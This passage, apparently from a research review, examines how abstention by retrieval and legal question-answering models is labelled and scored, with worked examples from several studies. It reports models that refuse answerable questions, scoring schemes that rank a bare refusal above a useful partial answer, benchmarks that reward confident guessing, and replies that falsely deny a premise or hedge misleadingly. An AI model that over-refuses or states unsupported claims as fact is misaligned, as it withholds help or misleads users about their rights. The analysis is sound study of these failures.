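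The labelling rule in the legal study affects more than the counts, because Franzone and colleagues were building training data for reward models, which score replies so that other models can learn from the scores. They gave four open models 100 expert-written questions, each with several sets of passages, and left the passage that supported the answer out of half of the sets. They then labelled each reply as attempted, abstained or unusable. A reply that says the context is insufficient but still gives a substantive answer counts as attempted. One example in the judge's instructions is a reply that says the context is limited but that the answer is "likely no" because the legal rule requires notice.

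When the supporting passage is missing, their scheme ranks any abstention above any attempt. The bare reply "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question" would rank above the hedged reply to the dry cleaner, even though she could learn from the hedged reply which section is missing and what the rest of the law suggests. A reward model trained on such pairs will presumably learn to prefer the less useful reply. The rule does guard against rewarding a model for adding a token caveat to a guess. But because it gives both kinds of reply the same label, it can't distinguish such a guess from a careful partial answer.

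### Refusals and hedges in a study of Korean policy reports

Khoeurn and colleagues show how much a yes-or-no label can leave out. Their system, MARO, has five stages that plan a search, retrieve passages, choose between drafts, write an answer with citations and check it. They compared it with a simple system that retrieves eight passages and answers in one step, with instructions to say so if the passages don't contain the answer. Both systems used the same open model and received 100 questions about 245 reports in each of three runs. Ten of the questions had no answer in the reports. The team also tested a version of MARO with a guard, which replaces the answer with a refusal if the checking stage finds support for less than half of the answer's claims.

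| System | 10 unanswerable questions: refused / hedged / answered | 90 answerable questions: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18–19 / 0 / 71–72 |
| MARO | 0 / 7–9 / 1–3 | 0 / 0–1 / 89–90 |
| MARO with guard | 5–7 / 3–5 / 0 | 7–11 / 1–7 / 75–78 |

The simple system refused every unanswerable question, but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. In roughly half of those false refusals, the eight passages it had retrieved included at least one needed for the answer, which suggests that the strict instruction was a cause. MARO never gave a clean refusal. When asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, it said the material didn't give the figure, then offered the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020. A hurried reader could easily mistake those figures for the answer.

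If the only labels are "abstention" and "answer", MARO's results depend on which label hedged responses get. If they count as abstentions, MARO looks almost ideal, because it abstains on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions and wrongly abstains on at most one of the other 90. If they count as answers, it fails all ten unanswerable questions. A user would get no warning about the bus subsidies from either result.

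The ten unanswerable questions also changed how the systems ranked on correctness, which the team scored from 0 to 2. Two stripped-down versions of MARO, without the planning, choosing and checking stages, scored about 0.1 points higher than simple retrieval on the 90 answerable questions, but 0.037 and 0.010 points lower over all 100. The simple system's clean refusals could score the full two points each, and the stripped-down versions lost more on the ten unanswerable questions than they had gained on the rest. Full MARO's lead over simple retrieval shrank from 0.141 to 0.060 points.

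The size of MARO's lead thus depends on how many unanswerable questions the testers happened to write. On unanswerable questions, MARO scored an average of about 0.67 points lower than simple retrieval. At these averages, its lead would disappear once unanswerable questions made up about 17% of the test. However, of the leads and deficits just given, only MARO's 0.141 is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study shows that the ranking is fragile, not that simple retrieval is better.

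### Checking labels against human readers

Khoeurn and colleagues checked two ways of identifying refusals against human reviewers. The model judge that scored correctness also filled in a field on abstention, which matched the reviewers' verdicts in 45 of 80 cases, when a coin toss would match 40 on average. A keyword rule matched in 67, so the team used the rule and discarded the judge's field.

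They don't establish why the judge did so badly, but one reviewer's mistake suggests a possible reason. The reviewer first thought the question was whether a refusal would be appropriate, not whether the reply had refused, and had to rate those replies again. The judge's field was called "abstention_correct", which could be misread the same way.

Raw agreement can flatter a labeller, since two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

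kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each kept using the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the Korean study, the keyword rule and the reviewers agreed on 67 of 80 cases, or 0.8375. The rule labelled half of the cases as refusals, so chance agreement is 0.5 whatever proportion the reviewers labelled as refusals. Kappa is therefore (0.8375 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.675, which is respectable but not close to perfect.

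That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The 80 verdicts cover only 20 different replies, because several reviewers read the same ones. The rule labelled all ten of the simple system's replies as refusals and none of MARO's, so labelling replies only by which system wrote them would have given the same score. Nobody checked whether the rule correctly separates hedges from answers, even though the study's description of MARO depends on that distinction.

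Kappa can also look too low when nearly all cases fall into one category. In the Victorian study, four model judges labelled whether the passages supported each attempted reply, and agreed 84.3% of the time. But because 86% of the labels were "fully supported", chance agreement was 74.7%, and Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two judges, was only 0.379. When all cases fall into one category, kappa is undefined. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word refusals, reports 100% agreement between a judge and human labels on whether 77 replies contained a hedge. None of the replies did, so the agreement gives no evidence that the judge can recognise one.

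The four model judges in the Victorian study agreed 99.9% of the time on whether a reply was an attempt or an abstention, with a kappa of 0.998. This shows that a precise rule can remove almost all ambiguity for models that follow the same instructions. Franzone and colleagues had no legal experts check the labels, so the result doesn't show that a lawyer would accept the rule. Agreement was lower between human coders in the study by Magesh and colleagues, who labelled responses as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. When a second coder relabelled 48 responses, the coders agreed on 85.4%, with a kappa of 0.77.

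Two other studies suggest that judges tend to classify too many replies as abstentions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models that carry out tasks refrain from acting when they should. Its judge differed from the majority of three human labellers on four of 200 replies, all of which only the judge considered abstentions. The researchers had told the judge what did and didn't count as abstaining in each type of situation, which may explain the low error rate. The labellers were among the study's authors, but a separate round with labellers outside that group produced only two disagreements in 80.

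Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a larger gap. Their judge matched a human on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. Only the judge counted the reply as an abstention in ten of the other 16 cases, and only the human did in the remaining six, so the judge's total was just four too high. A judge can therefore estimate an abstention rate fairly well while mislabelling many individual replies.

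Xie and colleagues consider this bias acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any one model. But their check used 100 replies from a single model, so it can't confirm that. If the judge tends to mistake hedges for abstentions, a model that hedges as often as MARO would benefit far more than one that refuses outright.

### Denying that the thing exists

A model can also avoid an unanswerable question by claiming that its subject doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues gave 27 models 1,000 questions about the game Minecraft, 300 of them about features added after March 2025, the cutoff date for the wiki pages the models could search. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, and the correct answer is 4 points. Gemma 4 31B replied that its context didn't contain the answer, and Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8. Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armour is "not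 a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points.

The team labels these three replies as an abstention, an attempted answer and a premise denial. In a premise denial, the model states as fact that the thing in the question doesn't exist, when it has no way of knowing. "I would need to know whether copper horse armour exists" is still an abstention, because the model is expressing doubt.

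The same mistake would be serious in law. Suppose the legislature has just added a section 9A that exempts small dry cleaners. The owner of one asks about it, and a model working from last year's text tells her that there is no section 9A. She may believe it and give up an exemption she is entitled to. The model could safely say that its copy of the regulations contains no such section. A model given the complete, current regulations could also correct an owner who was wrong about the section. "There is no section 9A" can therefore be a useful correction or an unfounded denial, and a judge that sees only the question and the reply can't tell which.

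These labels are harder for human readers to assign than for the model judge. Three students labelled 70 replies, with equal numbers from each of the judge's three categories. The average kappa was 0.57 between two students and 0.74 between a student and the judge. The judge matched the students' majority label on 96% of the replies (kappa 0.93). Most disagreements involved replies that began with the abstention sentence from the instructions and then denied that the item existed. Merging abstentions and premise denials into one category raised kappa to 0.67 between students and 0.82 between students and the judge. The sample is small and may contain far more borderline labels than a random one would, but the judge seems usable here.

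Some of the main findings depend on whether premise denials count as abstentions. Under the team's strict rule, which counts only acknowledged ignorance, models abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions when they had no pages to search. Under the lenient rule, which also counts premise denials, the average was 49.5%. With one round of searching, the model Command A abstained far more often than the Qwen3.5 family under the strict rule (69.7% to 35.1%), but slightly less often under the lenient rule (72.0% to 73.9%).

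The choice of rule also affects the question AbstentionBench raised about reasoning. Under the strict rule, switching on step-by-step reasoning without searching significantly lowered abstention in eight of 13 models and raised it in none. Under the lenient rule, it lowered abstention in three and raised it in five. In this test, then, reasoning often replaced "I don't know" with "it doesn't exist", and whether that counts as a loss of caution depends on the label. One round of searching, however, raised abstention for most models under both rules.

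### Labels for mixed replies

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose that a legal reply should be able to carry several labels at once. They argue that testers should ask whether the law supports each claim that could change what the user does. Separately, testers should ask whether the model chose a suitable way to respond. A response can combine any of six acts:

- answer, when the available authority supports the claim in the user's situation
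- narrow, when it supports only part of what the user asked about
- ask, when a missing fact would change the answer or the authority that governs it
- warn, when the user could make a foreseeable and harmful mistake
- correct, when the question contains a false legal premise
- abstain, when the available material supports no useful claim

Under this scheme, the hedged reply to the dry cleaner gets two labels, narrowing and warning. It would get a third if the model also asked her to send section 9. Abstaining here means declining to draw a specific unsupported conclusion, and the model should normally still help with the rest.

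In Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) extends this to 60 days when a party is the United States or a federal agency, as here. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three possible replies.

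In the first reply, the model answers "Yes" and cites the 30-day rule. The rule is real and on topic, so the reply would pass a test that only checks citations, but the rule doesn't govern this case. A user who read this reply on day 40 would think it was too late to appeal. In another reply, the model declines to give legal advice, mentions that the federal rules set the deadline and recommends a lawyer. Nothing in this reply is false, but it fails because it leaves out the 60-day rule. In the successful reply, the model gives the ordinary deadline, explains the exception for federal agencies and tells the user to check who the parties are.

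They also wrote a matching version of this question in which the opponent is a private company. In that version, the plain answer "Yes, 30 days" passes every check, so the scheme doesn't simply reward caution. A reply that refuses to discuss deadlines fails on both versions.

Besides the six acts, annotators label how well each authority supports the claim it is paired with. They use the label "unsettled" when valid sources conflict or no controlling source resolves the point. Taranukhin and Shwartz want annotators to preserve such disagreement rather than force a consensus, and want models to earn credit for identifying it. But the label covers both the question of what "storing" means, on which two appeal courts differ, and the question about bald tyres, on which no court has ruled. Only the first calls for a disagreement report. None of the six acts is "report a disagreement" either, so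 a tester would need extra labels to record whether a reply gave both sides. The section on disagreement discusses this grading problem.

The tester scores a response by comparing its acts with those an ideal response would contain, using a measure called F1 that the next section explains. A veto overrides this score if a reply to a high-risk question states an unsupported deadline, eligibility rule or similar claim as settled law. The reply then gets zero for its choice of response. The flat "Yes" about the 30-day deadline would trigger this veto. A reply gets only limited credit if it asks a useful question but also claims too much, or if it refuses everything when it could have given a narrower answer. The ranking in the Victorian training data is the opposite of that last rule, because it places a bare refusal above any partial answer once the supporting passage is gone.

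Taranukhin and Shwartz tested the labels on six questions with three replies each. They wrote all 18 replies by hand, designed them to succeed or fail in particular ways, and extracted 42 pairs of claims and authorities from them. The pilot shows that the labels can be applied, but it doesn't measure how often real models fail or whether two lawyers working separately would choose the same labels. The line between narrowing and warning looks especially easy to dispute. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 questions, replies from several public systems and two annotators for each reply. They estimate that a first full benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

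## Scoring answers, errors and abstentions

To score the labelled replies, the tester has to decide how many points each kind of reply gets. An invented test of 100 questions about the solvent regulations shows how much this decision affects the score. The supplied text contains the answers to 80 questions, and the tester has removed the section needed to answer the other 20. Model A answers all 100 questions, and Model B declines 30.

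| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered right | 68 | 62 |
| Answerable, answered wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 14 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 20 | 4 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 0 | 16 |

Every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong, even a lucky guess. Model A scores higher than model B if only correct answers count, 68 to 62, but it also gives 32 wrong answers, while B gives 8.

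### From counts to measures

Nearly all the measures in published tests are ratios of these five counts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answered / all questions | 100% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Reliable accuracy | right answers / answered | 68% | 62/70 = 89% |
| False abstention rate | answerable declined / answerable | 0% | 14/80 = 17.5% |
| Wrong-answer rate on unanswerable questions | unanswerable answered / unanswerable | 100% | 4/20 = 20% |
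| Abstention precision | unanswerable declined / all declined | undefined | 16/30 = 53% |
| Abstention recall | unanswerable declined / unanswerable | 0% | 16/20 = 80% |

Reliable accuracy means little without coverage, since a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ChatGPT Astra had the highest reliable accuracy, 54%, but declined 69% of all questions. The measure also depends on how many questions have no answer. Half of the Arctic items lack a correct option, so a model that never declines can't exceed 50% on the full set, even if it answers every answerable question correctly.

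Precision and recall pull against each other, and many papers combine them in an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For B this gives 64%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so a model can't make up for very poor precision with perfect recall. Taranukhin and Shwartz apply the same formula to the acts in a mixed reply. Suppose the model should narrow, warn and ask, but it only narrows and warns. Its precision is then 100%, its recall 67% and its F1 80%.

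A model that refuses too much can still get a high abstention F1. A model that declined every Arctic question would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. Astra, the best of the eight models tested, scored 62%.

A different harmonic mean avoids this. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of models that read images and text to try to make them abstain more appropriately. They scored the results with the harmonic mean of performance on answerable questions and the abstention rate on unanswerable ones. B gets 77.5% of the answerable questions right and declines 80% of the unanswerable ones, so its harmonic mean is 79%. A gets 85% of the answerable questions right but declines none of the unanswerable ones, so its harmonic mean is zero. A model that declined everything would also get zero.

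Another advantage of this score is that it doesn't depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose B behaves as before on a test with 50 of each. It would now decline about nine answerable questions and 40 unanswerable ones, and its precision would rise from 53% to 82%. Its harmonic mean would stay at 79%, because each part is calculated from only one kind of question. Nobody knows what share of a lawyer's questions lack an answer in the documents at hand, so precision on a test is a poor guide to how often an abstention in practice will be justified.

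### Different definitions of recall

Papers also define "recall" differently. AbstentionBench uses the definition in the table above. The Arctic benchmark, following a survey by Wen and colleagues, divides the number of correct abstentions by that number plus all wrong answers, including wrong answers to questions that had a correct option. B's recall is then 16/(16 + 4 + 4), or 67% rather than 80%. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 46.9% of the Arctic questions with no correct option, which is its recall in the ordinary sense, but its published figures imply only about 39% under the benchmark's own definition.

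One argument for the wider Arctic definition is that a model about to give a wrong answer would do better to decline, whether the fault lies in the documents or in its own reasoning. Ordinary recall ignores B's four wrong answers to answerable questions. If B had declined those questions, its ordinary F1 would have fallen from 64% to 59%, because they would count as false abstentions. The Arctic definition removes this penalty, since B's F1 would be 59% either way, but like the ordinary one it gives B no credit for withholding four wrong answers.

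*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that can answer from memory or from a retrieved passage, and counts an abstention as correct when both answers would have been wrong. This rewards a model for abstaining when it would fail, but it also means that the set of "unanswerable" questions differs between models. F1 still rewards refusal under this rule. Working from memory alone, the small model Qwen-2.5-3B answered only 6.3% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong, but its F1 of 62% was the second highest of the eight methods tested with that model.

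### Why guessing wins

As Demir pointed out, accuracy favours a model that always guesses, because a guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average and declining earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best reply under such a score, whatever the model believes about the answer.

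They argue that this helps to explain why models keep inventing facts, because developers choose and tune models by such scores. They reviewed ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair reply that contains factual errors. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, none is devoted to law, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes tests with "I don't know" as a correct answer. However, scores on these ten benchmarks were among those that developers advertised.

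OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two real models much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

That lead seems to reflect willingness to guess rather than knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a similar comparison in which o4-mini led GPT-5-mini 20.6% to 16.0%. When they told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%.

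The 2026 paper also tests a method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. With this check, GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from about 44% to 14%, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. The other three models tested showed the same pattern. A developer who judged the check by accuracy, the usual score, would therefore reject it, though the experiment doesn't establish that developers have made such choices.

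### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. The tester picks a confidence target t between 0 and 1 and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes the instruction and the score agree. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

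p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score exactly when p is greater than t. When p equals t, the expected score is zero whether the model answers or declines.

The penalty rises steeply with the target. The table gives total scores over the 100 questions.

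| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −28 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −220 | −10 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) At that target, A would have scored higher by declining every question. The models tie at a target of 0.2 because A gives 30 more answers than B, with six more right and 24 more wrong, and so the extra answers have a success rate of 20%. They raise A's score above B's only if the target is below 0.2.

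Coverage and reliable accuracy are enough to calculate the score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives a formula equivalent to

average score per question = coverage × (reliable accuracy − t) / (1 − t)

For B at a target of 0.75, this is 0.70 × (0.886 − 0.75)/0.25, or 0.38. A model outscores one that declines every question only if its reliable accuracy exceeds the target, so A's score drops below zero once t passes 0.68, and B's once t passes 0.89. At a target of 0.5, both real models in OpenAI's example score below zero. GPT-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious one, scores −4 per 100 questions, far better than o4-mini's −51, but it still answers too often.

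Other papers use the same rule with different numbers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a right answer 1 − t points and a wrong one −t, which at a target of 0.85 means 0.15 and −0.85. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues instead gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a target of 0.75, A then scores 68, B scores 84.5 and a model that declines everything scores 75, so their order is unchanged. A penalty of L points corresponds to a target of L/(1 + L), so the 100-point penalty in the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues corresponds to 100/101, or about 99%.

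The arithmetic is not new. Moon traces the rule for when to answer to work by Chow in 1970, and several school and university entrance exams have deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals: stating the target in every question, and doing so in the main benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests, which leaderboards mostly omit.

### Who sets the target

Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They think an arbitrary or even random confidence target is acceptable as long as the model is told what it is.

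That may be enough for comparing models, but a legal user needs to know which target fits her situation, and this depends on the harm of an abstention as well as the harm of a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, the target is 75%. Those values roughly fit the lawyer with a research subscription, but for the dry cleaner an abstention might be worth −1. Answering is then better for her whenever p − 3(1 − p) > −1, which means p is above 50%, so the same model should answer her more readily than it answers the lawyer.

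Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. If the model wrongly tells her to register, she fills in a form for nothing, but if it wrongly tells her not to, she may be fined. A single penalty treats these errors alike. The 2026 paper concedes that errors differ in severity, and gives the example that overstating how many passengers a lift can carry is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student revise. A tester can set a separate penalty for each kind of error, as one does for wrong citations in the next section, but then has to defend each penalty.

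The exact target often matters less than this suggests when choosing between two particular models. B beats A at every target above 0.2, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good should prefer B. That surely includes most people with a legal problem. If a tester publishes all five counts, readers can redo this calculation with their own estimates of harm and benefit.

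A harder limitation is that the rule has only three categories. The tester has to label the hedged reply to the dry cleaner as an answer or an abstention before scoring it, and the total depends on that choice. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and call their own scheme "a false trichotomy", but they prefer it to the two categories of right and wrong.

### Whether models can follow it

Stating a target helps only if the model acts on it, and the penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues tested had little effect on most models. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally abstained more as the target rose. But all four scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, so declining every question would have scored higher.

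More abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the target. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all to the target.

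Moon's check for this is simple enough to use in any legal test. A model whose confidence in an answer stays the same should never decline a question at a low target and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, some models did this or otherwise broke the rule on up to 40% of the questions. These models had at most eight billion parameters, so the failure may not carry over to larger ones. But wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases of the prompt to find one that worked well.

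Training has not yet solved the problem reliably. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to train one model to follow any confidence target varied the target across its full range, which made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

A tester can still apply the penalty without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues object that the model then can't know how cautious to be, but they also admit that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. The dry cleaner won't specify one, so a test that omits it measures the behavior she will get. Including a threshold in the test measures whether a developer could adjust that behavior for her.

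### Risk-coverage curves

A and B each have one combination of coverage and errors, called an operating point. B looks better at most targets, but A's confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones just as well as B's, even if A never uses it to abstain. To find out, the tester needs a confidence score for each of A's answers. The tester ranks the answers by score, keeps only the most confident ones, and calculates the risk, which is the share of the kept answers that are wrong (100% minus reliable accuracy). Repeating this for every possible cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve.

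Suppose that A's confidence scores turn out to be informative:

| Answers kept from A | Right | Wrong | Risk | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 68 | 32 | 32% | −28 | −220 |
| The 70 most confident | 64 | 6 | 9% | 46 | 10 |
| The 40 most confident | 39 | 1 | 2.5% | 36 | 30 |

At the same 70% coverage as B, A now gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and it scores better at both targets. The original comparison measured where each model set its cut-off for answering, and A had not set one. If A's confidence scores had been uninformative, its risk would have stayed near 32% at every cut-off, and B's lead would have been justified. A's single operating point in the original comparison would have been the same whether or not its scores were informative.

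The best cut-off also depends on the target. At a target of 0.75 the tester should keep 70 answers, and at 0.9 only 40. The curves for two models can also cross, in which case one model is safer for a user who wants most questions answered and the other is safer for a user who wants only the surest answers.

Zhu and colleagues compared a curve of this kind with ordinary prompting. Their system, SABER, uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely its answer from memory and its answer from the retrieved passage are to be right. It declines when both estimates fall below a threshold, which the team varied from 0.05 to 0.95 to trace the curve. Each prompt that allowed the model to say "I don't know" produced one point. With the strongest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.8% of the questions and got 28.8% of those answers wrong. When SABER answered the same share of questions, its error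 rate was about half that. For all four models tested, every prompt's point lay on the worse side of SABER's curve.

Part of that lead may come from training, because SABER's estimators learned from examples in the same benchmark that were labelled right or wrong, while the prompts did not use such examples. Still, the results show that a model's internal activity can carry information about errors that is not reflected in when it says "I don't know".

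A curve can also mislead, because a tester can pick the threshold that gives the best result after seeing all of it. Hasanov and colleagues guarded against this by using separate questions to choose a threshold for each method before running the test. Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout their main comparison, and found that the score hardly changed between 0.40 and 0.55.

A cut-off may not suit new questions, even if it was chosen fairly. Moon used labelled questions to correct the model's confidence scores, then applied targets in code instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. This guaranteed that a higher target never led to more answers. But when the correction was based on one collection of trivia questions and tested on another, the method scored below the plain "I abstain" instruction at a target of 0.75. A cut-off tuned on tax questions would need to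 be checked again before anyone relied on it for questions about solvent regulations.

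## When the right court holding is missing

Demir's test of ten models applies these measures to case law. A lawyer who cites an earlier case relies on its holding, the court's ruling on a point of law given the facts before it. American judges often put a short summary of the holding in brackets after the citation. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) used these summaries to build CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with the summary removed, and the model has to pick the right summary from five candidates.

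One passage concerns the unauthorised use of a restaurant's name and cites *CommScope v. CommScope*. In the correct candidate holding, the claimant has a case because the defendant deliberately registered a company name confusingly similar to the claimant's trademark. One of the wrong candidates is about a government that failed to buy insurance. Zheng and colleagues took the wrong candidates from other citations, choosing those worded most like the correct one. They measured this with TF-IDF similarity, which scores the overlap in words between two texts from 0 to 1 and gives rare words more weight. They excluded candidates that scored above 0.75, because two nearly identical holdings would make the question impossible to answer. A law student who tried the task got 94% right.

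The right holding is always on CaseHOLD's list, but a lawyer checking a citation has no such guarantee. Demir therefore added a sixth option, which states that none of the listed holdings is the one the passage cites the case for. In a random 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with the most similarly worded holding from another question, under the same similarity cap of 0.75. This made the sixth option correct. Replacements had an average similarity of 0.28 to the removed holding, against 0.30 for CaseHOLD's own wrong options, so they shouldn't stand out.

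In one altered question, a court declines to create a remedy that only looks better for the appellant in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. The replacement holding comes from a different case and also mentions remedies, but it compares a claim raised too late with a remedy pursued too late. All six ordinary language models in the test chose it. A lawyer who relied on that answer would cite a real case for something it doesn't support, as parties did in 933 of the matters in Charlotin's database.

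### Decision models

The other four models were decision models, also called System One models. The user gives a decision model a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. It is built on a language model but writes no text, unlike a generative model, such as the one behind an ordinary chatbot, which writes its reply piece by piece.

The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. Its founder explains in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that generative models learn to produce replies that people prefer or that a program can verify, whereas TypeSafe trained Jev to give probabilities that match how often it is right. Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer that isn't on the list. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports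 that Jev must pick an option even when all are wrong, and can decline only if the list includes an option for declining. If the list has five wrong holdings and no sixth option, Jev will attribute one of them to the case.

Decision models also give no reasons, so they can flag a doubtful citation for a lawyer but can't explain what is wrong with it. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, considers the lack of reasons a step backwards, although he adds that the reasons a generative model gives may not be accurate.

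### Results

Every model received the same one-sentence instruction. The generative models had to reply with the letter of one option or "NONE". The table shows eight of the ten models. It gives wrong picks, where the model chose a holding although none was right, as a share of the 1,670 altered questions, and false abstentions as a share of the other 3,644.

| Model | Type | Accuracy, original five options | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
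|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

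Jev and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored three points apart on the original task, but Haiku made wrong picks well over twice as often. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on the original task, but their rates of wrong picks differed by 19 points, partly because pplx-decider was more willing to answer.

Jev has the fewest wrong picks in the table, but that figure makes it look better than it is. The untrained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Demir used in a separate experiment, had an even lower rate of wrong picks, 21.8%, because it chose "none" on most questions, including 58.1% of those that had a right holding.

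Wrong picks also exclude errors the models made when the right holding was present. The published rates imply that Jev chose a wrong holding on about 12.7% of the questions that included the right one, and Gemini on about 10.0%. Counting both kinds of error, Jev chose roughly 960 wrong holdings across the whole test and Gemini 995, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jev also declined about 800 more questions that it could have answered.

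At these rates, Jev therefore gives fewer wrong citations than the other only if the right holding is missing from more than about a quarter of the questions. Demir removed it from 31% of them, but nobody knows how often it is missing in a lawyer's real searches.

A decision model's probabilities can be more informative than the option it picks. Suppose a tester randomly draws one question that includes the right holding and one that doesn't. Jev gives "none" a higher probability on the question missing the holding about 78% of the time, and pplx-decider does so about 89% of the time. So pplx-decider is better at telling the two kinds of question apart, even though it made nearly twice as many wrong picks as Jev. A user could make pplx-decider more cautious by treating a question as unanswerable whenever the probability of "none" passes a chosen threshold, even if another option has a higher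 probability. The generative models returned only a letter, so users can't adjust them this way.

Demir suspects that training explains the difference between the two types of model, since developers reward generative models for answering and decision models for accurate probabilities. The table only partly supports this, because Gemini, a generative model, made fewer wrong picks than three of the four decision models. The closest to a direct comparison is between the two versions of GPT-6 Luna. The decision version made somewhat fewer wrong picks than the generative version, but it also declined more answerable questions and was less accurate.

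The experiment with Qwen3-8B is better evidence that training matters. Demir trained one copy on 10,000 questions to match Jev's probabilities, without showing it any correct answers, and another copy on the correct answers. The first was close to Jev, with 31.2% wrong picks and 24.6% false abstentions. The second had 38.1% wrong picks and 7.2% false abstentions, and was right on 74.9% of all the questions, compared with 63.8% for the first. So the same small model became more or less cautious depending on what it learned from. Demir trained each copy only once, so small differences between them mean little.

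### The cost of a second opinion

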